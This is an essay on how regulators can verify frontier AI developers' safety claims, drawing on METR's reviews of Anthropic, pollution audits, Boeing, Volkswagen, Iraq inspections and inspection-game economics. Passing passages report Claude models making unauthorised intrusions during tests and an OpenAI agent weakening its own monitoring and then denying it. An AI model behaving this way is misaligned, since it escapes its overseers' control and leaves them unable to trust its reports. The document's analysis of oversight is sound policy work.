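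METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold them, but readers need such examples to judge the monitoring. Redaction for security therefore tends to make a company's safeguards look stronger in the public report than in the full one, even if the company is completely honest. Regulators should assume this about any redacted safety report and ask for the full version.

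In one respect, METR had less to work with for its October review than it had a year earlier, because it had no evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It could therefore test Anthropic's reasoning but not verify the underlying facts. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had supplied other internal materials and written answers, and let METR interview staff. Both times, Anthropic decided how much access to give.

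METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covering the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting a reviewer that had criticised it. A less confident company could legally have stopped inviting METR.

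### More access, but less evidence in public

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR much deeper access. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

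On 5 November, METR published two results from a high-access assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report.

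The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

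Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, but that review was based on little access. The November assessment was based on far more, but readers have to take much of it on trust because they can't see the full version. A regulator can avoid this tradeoff if it can read the full version in confidence. The AI Office could request it from Anthropic under Article 91 if it needs it to assess compliance.

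Preparing material for outside evaluators can also help a developer find problems it had overlooked. Anthropic's first search of its test logs found three intrusions by Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

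That is good evidence that an honest company can learn from having to hand over its records, but weak evidence about a dishonest company, which would choose what to hand over. The episode also shows a risk of using outsiders, because one evaluation partner had built all four tests in which Claude reached the open internet by mistake.

Even an evaluator given a laptop and a desk at a developer's office depends on employees who are willing to talk, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made some employees more careful about what they say.

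### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditor independence comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years.

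The economists randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the economists assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, tiny particles in smoke, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met the standard when it didn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better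 auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

The Illinois audit has more in common with Gujarat's old system than with the new one.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 |
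|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| What the fee depends on | A deal with the plant | A fixed rate, plus accuracy in the second year | Anything except the audit's result |
| Who repeats some of the checks | Nobody as a matter of routine | Independent technical staff | Nobody that the act names |

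The Illinois ban on fees that depend on an audit's result is useful, but it doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer. An auditor who earns $1 million a year from a developer, and expects to keep the work for five more years if the developer is happy, has $5 million at stake even though no payment depends on a finding.

Illinois could fix some of this cheaply. Its act already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering the law, so legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state choose the auditors. Officials wouldn't need to repeat many checks either. If an auditor falsified ten findings and officials rechecked one finding in five at random, they would have about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one false finding.

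There is little reason to expect the same results from AI companies. An inspector in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions with a probe and compare the reading with a legal limit, but an AI auditor often has to judge whether a test was hard enough or a safeguard adequate. Honest experts may disagree about that, so a recheck wouldn't always show who was wrong. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, while there are only a handful of frontier developers and few people qualified to audit them, so random assignment would quickly become rotation among the same few firms.

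The experiment also tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat checks. A state that copied only one of them might see a much smaller improvement.

### Boeing's own certifiers

Aviation is a cautionary example of going further and letting a company's employees do the regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed aircraft makers to certify parts of their own designs. The company selects and pays the employees who do this work on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in this system, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 staff.

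Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it false readings. A US House committee investigated the aircraft's design and certification and published its *Final Committee Report* in 2020.

The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and none told the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

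The FAA had the legal power to examine MCAS closely, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing and didn't understand how the system had changed during development. The AI Office could make a similar mistake, because it has about 40 people to assess frontier models and will be tempted to rely on a company's own safety team instead. An outside auditor who gets most of her income from one developer could have much the same conflict of interest as the Boeing representatives who did the FAA's checks.

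Outside AI evaluators are more independent than the Boeing employees who checked the company's aircraft for the FAA. Boeing controlled those employees' careers, whereas METR's researchers work for a separate organization and can publish their disagreements. Airline safety had also improved for decades while the FAA delegated checks to manufacturers. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve individual representatives and banned companies from interfering with them. AI regulators would find even that reform hard to copy, because the FAA had detailed technical standards for its representatives to apply, and an aircraft design stays in service for decades while a frontier model may be out of date within months.

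## Whether a floor can bind a developer that sets out to deceive

At least four Boeing employees knew about a damaging simulator test and didn't tell the FAA, which had every right to know. A frontier developer could hide a skipped test or an unlisted model in much the same way. A sceptic could therefore argue that legal safety floors fail to restrain the companies that most need restraint:

1. Most of a regulator's evidence about a developer comes from the developer.
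2. A developer that wants to deceive controls that evidence and can make it look right.
3. A developer that expects to get away with a breach has no financial reason to obey.

So the floor binds only the developers that were willing to meet it anyway.

If all three premises hold, SB 53 and similar laws mostly create work for honest companies. The sceptic's argument applies best to California, where officials read what developers send them and can't test a model. It applies less well to the EU, where the AI Office can examine models directly, and least well to models already on sale, which thousands of outsiders use every day.

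The premise about control is also too strong. To keep a lie going, a company has to control every record that could contradict it. It can rewrite its own test log, but not a cloud provider's invoices, an electricity company's meter readings or the logs of an organisation that its agents attacked. Outside AI, evidence of this kind exposed Volkswagen's diesel emissions and Iraq's secret nuclear programme after official inspectors had already been checking for years.

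### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that kept pollution within the legal limit during official tests but not in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

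Regulators had several chances to detect Volkswagen's software. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that carmakers had to certify each model and then test cars again after production. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither the company's follow-up tests nor the EPA's showed a problem. The European system relied more on government testing before sale, and it missed the software too. The EPA's laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, but independence alone wasn't enough when the official tests were predictable.

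The people who discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the emissions centre at West Virginia University. It hired the centre to test three cars in the spring of 2013, in a laboratory and on the road. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen engine exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. A BMW diesel met its targets, which made it hard to argue that the standard was impossible to meet.

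These results showed a gap between laboratory and road emissions, but they didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and told regulators that a voluntary recall would fix it. The EPA and its Californian counterpart kept investigating and demanded a better explanation. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating on 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the university submitted its final report. An AI developer could replace its best model more than once in that time.

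The AI Office could copy the road test for any model on sale by comparing how the model behaves in an official evaluation with how it behaves on ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't connect with the regulator. Academics and journalists can do the same without anyone's permission. A large gap would justify a formal request for information, and a rival's model without such a gap would weaken the developer's excuses.

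But this works only for a model that outsiders can reach, so it wouldn't help with model B, which never leaves the company. An AI developer could also explain away a bad result more easily than Volkswagen could, because the adequacy of a safeguard, unlike a car's emissions, is a matter of judgement.

### How inspectors found Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The visits could show whether the declared nuclear material was where Iraq said it was, but they revealed very little about whether Iraq had declared everything. The AI Office has the same problem with model B.

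After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear materials and facilities, and sent in the IAEA. Iraq's first declaration denied that it had any material usable in weapons. In May, inspectors visited Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers. They noticed that the site had needed a huge supply of electricity and had a large number of identical distribution cabinets, neither of which made sense for a transformer factory.

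Reconnaissance photographs then showed that Iraqis had dug up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha and taken them away right after the inspectors went home. Experts who had worked on the American atomic bomb programme in the 1940s studied pictures of Tarmiya's buildings. The discs turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium, the step that makes it usable in a bomb.

A second team traced the equipment to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived at another camp without warning. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. Within days, Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never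 reported. In September another team seized documents in Baghdad, including a progress report on designing a weapon, and spent several days stuck in a car park because it refused to give them back.

None of these discoveries would have been enough alone. The electricity supply gave inspectors a reason to doubt the declaration, the photographs showed them where to look, and the unannounced visit produced the proof. The documents then revealed what the equipment was for.

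Even so, the inspectors missed a lot. An Australian delegate told the IAEA General Conference in 1991 that Iraq had secretly produced plutonium inside facilities that were under inspection. Iraq released much more information only after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995, according to FAS. By then, the IAEA had spent four years on the most intrusive inspections it had ever run and still had gaps in what it knew.

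As a result, the agency introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary agreement that requires participating states to provide more information and access (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*). By 2012, it was in force in 119 states, and the Carnegie Endowment (2012) wrote that the IAEA could now evaluate both the correctness and the completeness of Iraq's declarations.

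AI regulators can't expect powers like those the inspectors had in 1991, which followed a military defeat and came with spy photographs. They can more easily copy the comparison made at Tarmiya between a site's supposed purpose and the resources it uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers the objection that this can't work for AI because software is intangible. It replies that developing a model takes "hugely expensive equipment and energy", even if the objection may be true of a finished model. That answer is good for the training of large models but weaker for a skipped safety test, which may leave no physical trace.

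The IAEA is entitled to demand a "special inspection" of a state, but Kelley (2023), who worked as an inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that it has forfeited this right by hardly using it in about 50 years. He says the agency avoids such demands because each would risk a diplomatic crisis, and prefers informal visits that both sides can call voluntary. The AI Office prefers friendly dialogues, and could lose its power to evaluate models under Article 92 in the same way. If it evaluated a few models each year from companies that nobody suspected, an evaluation would look like routine supervision rather than an accusation.

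### How large a fine has to be

Whether a deceptive developer has a financial reason to obey depends on what it gains from a breach, the chance that it gets caught, and the penalty. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version, a fine deters a company if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain, so a regulator can make up for a low chance of detection with a large fine.

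Suppose a developer can gain $50 million by skipping a safeguard and launching a model early. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so even if the developer were certain to be caught and fined for one violation, it would still come out $49 million ahead. California would have to prove 50 violations, and impose the maximum penalty for each, to wipe out the gain. New York would have to prove 18, because its maximum rises to $3 million per violation after the first.

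In the EU the maximum fine would be 3% of $30 billion, or $900 million. The $50 million gain is 5.6% of that, so the fine deters the company if its chance of paying exceeds 5.6%. Even that may be hard to achieve, because the Commission would have to suspect a breach, find the evidence, prove the case and impose the full amount. If it usually imposed a third of the maximum, the chance would have to exceed 16.7%.

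Concealment makes this much harder. If an inspection finds a well-hidden breach only 5% of the time, the expected fine is $45 million, which is less than the gain even if the AI Office inspects every release. A second inspection would raise the chance of detection to almost 10%, but only if the inspector looked for different evidence, because repeating the first test would probably miss the breach again.

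Christoph points out that the AI Act's maximum fine is lower than those under the EU's data protection law (4% of turnover) and the Digital Services Act (6%). With a 4% maximum, the largest fine would be $1.2 billion and the necessary chance of detection would fall to 4.2%, so inspections that found only one breach in twenty would be just enough.

Real companies don't always make this calculation, or make it well. According to Yacobucci, the EPA had accused Volkswagen as early as 1973 of using a defeat device, and in 1998 Honda agreed to pay $267 million to settle similar accusations. Volkswagen went ahead with its diesel software anyway. Its managers may have thought nobody would find it, or the people who approved it may not have compared the risks with the benefits.

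### When lying adds nothing to the penalty

Suppose the breach is serious enough to deserve the full $900 million fine, and the AI Office asks the company whether it tested the safeguard. The company pays $900 million whether it tells the truth or is caught lying, provided that one cap covers both the breach and the false answer. With a 5% chance of exposure, lying cuts the expected fine to $45 million. Even with a 90% chance, it saves $90 million on average. So once the fine for the breach has reached the cap, the threat of a further fine can't make honesty cheaper than lying.

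The Commission can avoid this problem by keeping fines for admitted breaches well below the cap. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) found two advantages in letting offenders report themselves: the authority doesn't have to spend money detecting those who confess, and the offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

The discount would have to be very large, though. A company that faces a 5% chance of a $900 million fine saves money by confessing only if the reduced fine is below $45 million. And a company that gained $50 million by skipping the safeguard, then confessed and paid $40 million, would still be $10 million better off. Leniency can therefore help a regulator learn about breaches, but it can't deter them unless the chance of detection also rises.

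California's law treats a false statement as a separate violation, but the added penalty is at most $1 million per statement, which wouldn't change the developer's decision in this example.

### What else the company could lose

A company caught cheating loses more than the fine. Volkswagen also faced a recall of 11 million cars, and its chief executive resigned within days of the EPA's announcement, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. If lost customers, lawsuits and a forced withdrawal cost the AI developer another $1.1 billion, its total loss would be $2 billion. The necessary chance of detection would then fall to 2.5%, so a 5% chance would be more than enough.

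Losing access to a market may deter a company more than any fine. Every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate, so a carmaker that can't explain its emissions risks being unable to sell its cars there. Frontier AI developers don't need anything comparable. New York requires them to have a disclosure statement on file, but that is much easier than proving that a model meets a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would make deployment depend on compliance with a federal evaluation programme and impose steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a system would put the burden of explanation on the developer, but it would also delay honest companies whenever the evaluators fell behind.

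Personal liability could help too, because shareholders pay a company's fine while the executive who approved the early launch may keep a bonus for it. The fines in the AI Act and the three state laws fall on companies. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* compares an earlier federal draft with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company accounts, because the draft would require developers to designate senior compliance staff and have outsiders assess their internal controls. The post warns that such assessments tend to become box-ticking if the standard is vague. Even so, if a named executive had to sign each risk summary and was personally liable for any lie in it, a developer would find it harder to get a false one signed.

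All these losses still depend on the developer being caught. A developer that is confident it won't be caught will discount the lawsuits and the damage to its reputation just as heavily as the fine.

### Using a few inspections well

Mathematicians have studied how an inspector with limited resources should deal with someone who may be cheating. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an "inspection game" as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may want to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses of the idea in fields including disarmament, accounting and pollution control.

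If the AI Office always inspects the same company or always inspects in March, deceptive developers will break the rules at other companies or in other months. If it inspects every release, it will run out of staff. So it should inspect releases at random, just often enough that developers expect to lose more than they gain by cheating. In the running example, the share of releases it inspects, multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds a hidden breach, has to exceed 5.6%.

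The table applies this to 40 releases a year, the number assumed earlier for the EU, with a gain of $50 million and a fine of $900 million.

| Chance that an inspection finds a hidden breach | Share of releases to inspect | Inspections a year, out of 40 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6% | 3 |
| 50% | 11.1% | 5 |
| 25% | 22.2% | 9 |
| 10% | 55.6% | 23 |
| 5% | More than 100% | Not enough even at 40 |

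With its present staff, the AI Office could perhaps examine five or six releases a year in depth. That would be enough if each examination found half of the hidden breaches, but far too few if it found one in twenty. The office would therefore gain more from better evidence than from additional ordinary inspections.

The office should also announce its policy. In a version of the game where the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, von Stengel shows that committing to a random strategy in advance can induce legal behaviour, but only "as long as inspections remain". If the office promised five inspections a year and companies knew it had finished the fifth in September, they would know that no more were coming until January. It would do better to give every release the same chance of selection, publish that chance, and let the yearly total vary.

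The model assumes the inspector knows roughly what a breach is worth to the company and how likely an inspection is to find one. In practice, the AI Office knows neither. It could estimate the likelihood of detection by asking a cooperative developer to plant a few false entries in its records and counting how many the Office's inspectors found.

### Inspectors inside the company

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. An inspector who works in an AI developer's offices every day can notice things that don't appear in any file, such as a team nobody mentioned or a meeting about a model the developer didn't list.

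*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for AI companies. Independent evaluators would work continuously inside each developer, have the same access as employees who assess risk, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. METR tried a small version in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Evaluators had less access in the investigation at OpenAI that summer. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

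The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. But these promises are voluntary, so they don't answer the sceptic. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a voluntary system could expose well-meaning companies to legal and reputational trouble while shielding those that stay out. They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, which a deceptive company could use to avoid exposure. Embedded inspectors could catch such a company only if a law required it to admit them, and neither the AI Act's provisions on frontier models nor the three state laws do.

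Developers worry most that inspectors will learn trade secrets and take them to a rival. Other industries have dealt with this fairly well. Banks give inspectors from the European Central Bank a lockable office and read-only access to relevant systems. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before they accept pay from a bank they examined. Inspectors who use company laptops on site may even be safer than outsiders who connect over the internet, because thieves often break in with stolen passwords.

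Software might reduce the loss of secrecy further. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an AI could read all of a company's code and experiment logs and tell human inspectors only about possible violations. Inspectors would then have to be sure that the AI saw everything and that nobody had tricked it. That would be hard with current systems, given that one of OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring and then denied it.

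### Records and computing accounts

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and destroyed most of the records before inviting the IAEA to check. The inspectors could account for the nuclear material but had much more trouble reconstructing the weapons programme. Kelley's first lesson from those years is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly.

The state AI laws apply this lesson only to documents. Developers must keep the full versions of documents they redact, but the laws don't list the raw logs of tests and training runs. Legislators could require developers to keep those logs for five years as well. To make later changes detectable, each developer could send the regulator a hash of every log on the day it was made. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it no longer matches if someone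 edits the file. This would help protect a true record from later tampering, but it wouldn't help if the record was false from the start.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) extends the idea to whole data centres. A device would fingerprint and time-stamp all data entering or leaving the building. If a regulator later had doubts, the company would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic, and any undeclared work would leave traffic it couldn't explain.

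Accounting for computing use would be simpler. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the declared uses of computing are what the company says they are and checking that there are no undeclared uses. For the second check, the declared uses should add up to the total capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this accounting to prove that it had not trained a model above some threshold.

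Suppose a cloud company tells the AI Office that it supplied a developer with 150 million chip-hours over three months. The developer says it used 120 million of them to train model A, serve customers and run small experiments, which leaves 30 million unaccounted for. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, those hours are enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold in the three state laws. The office can now ask what the missing hours were used for, even if it has never heard of model B. The gap doesn't prove that B exists, because chips break down and training runs fail.

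The method is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, as several of the largest do, because the operator's figures come from the developer itself. In that case, a regulator would need figures from the electricity supplier or the chip manufacturer. The declared entries can also add up to the right total even if one of them is false, so someone has to check a sample of the work. And the regulator must know about every data centre the developer uses.

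Solving some of these problems requires equipment that isn't ready. Baker and colleagues list six possible layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that people could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation. They were writing about governments determined to hide a violation. A regulator dealing with one company has an easier task because it can demand records from local suppliers, which have no particular reason to lie for a customer.

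### Combining weak sources

A regulator can deter a breach by combining several sources, even if each is unlikely to expose it. Suppose a computing account, a random inspection and a comparison with another regulator's files each have only a 3% chance of exposing a particular breach. Each falls short of the 5.6% from the example, but if they are independent, their combined chance is 8.7%, which is enough to make the breach unprofitable. Inspectors in Iraq succeeded in roughly this way.

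Cross-checks probably require the least new work, because they use evidence that already exists. The EU's AI Office could compare a provider's answers with its published safety reports, its statements to investors and the planning documents for its data centres. California's Attorney General can subpoena a cloud company's invoices during an investigation. The most useful comparison is between what a developer tells the AI Office and what it tells California officials, because a developer that knew they compared its answers would have to give both the same account. Confidentiality rules hinder that comparison.

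| Evidence | Status in December 2026 | Cost in secrecy and security |
|---|---|---|
| Official tests of a model | In EU law, for models that the Act covers | Examiners may handle model weights, which thieves would want |
| Resident inspectors | Law for US nuclear plants; voluntary promises by some AI developers | Inspectors see trade secrets and could later join a rival |
| Preserved records | Partly in law, mainly for documentation | Stored logs may contain customers' data and need protection |
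| Computing accounts from data-centre operators | A proposal; not a duty in the AI Act or the three state laws | Reveals how much a developer trains and when |
| Fingerprints of data-centre traffic | A proposal | Reveals little content, but adds equipment to a sensitive connection |
| Cross-checks between sources | Possible under existing powers, within confidentiality rules | More officials hold the same secrets |

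Computing accounts deserve priority among the proposals. Each large cloud company would report a quarterly total. If one leaked, a rival would learn something about a developer's plans but would get no code, weights or research results. The accounts are also the only item in the table aimed directly at model B that doesn't require anyone to enter the developer's premises or install new equipment.

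### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

All of this assumes a developer that the law covers and that has something to lose. The laws cover foreign developers too, but a court in California can't easily collect a penalty from a company with no staff, property or bank account in the United States. The threat of losing customers is stronger against a foreign company that wants to sell in Europe. It has little effect on a developer that works only for its own government or gives its model away. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, an order to withdraw it can't remove the copies.

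Fines can also fail to deter a company with small revenues. A start-up with billions from investors may earn almost nothing while it trains a frontier model. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with turnover below €500 million faces at most €15 million. If the start-up gained $50 million by skipping a safeguard, that fine wouldn't deter it even if the Commission were certain to find out. SB 53's civil penalties wouldn't apply to the start-up.

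The FRONTIER Act, which six members of the House introduced on 23 July 2026, would deal with part of this. It would create a national framework for advanced AI (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, its basic duties on transparency and incident reporting would have no revenue floor and would apply from the day a developer crossed the computing threshold. For the heavier duties, it would count what a company spends on developing AI as well as what it earns. That is a better test for a deceptive developer, because training a frontier model requires a great deal of spending, and the company's suppliers keep records of what it pays them.

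Models below the computing threshold are harder to regulate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends excluding as much computing as possible from checks, because most of it couldn't support a large training run. This keeps inspectors out of universities and small businesses and lets them concentrate on a few big data centres. It also leaves smaller models unchecked, and at least one of Anthropic's accidental intrusions involved a model that the company didn't class as frontier. Regulators could lower the threshold as smaller models become more capable, but the same few officials would then have more companies to watch.
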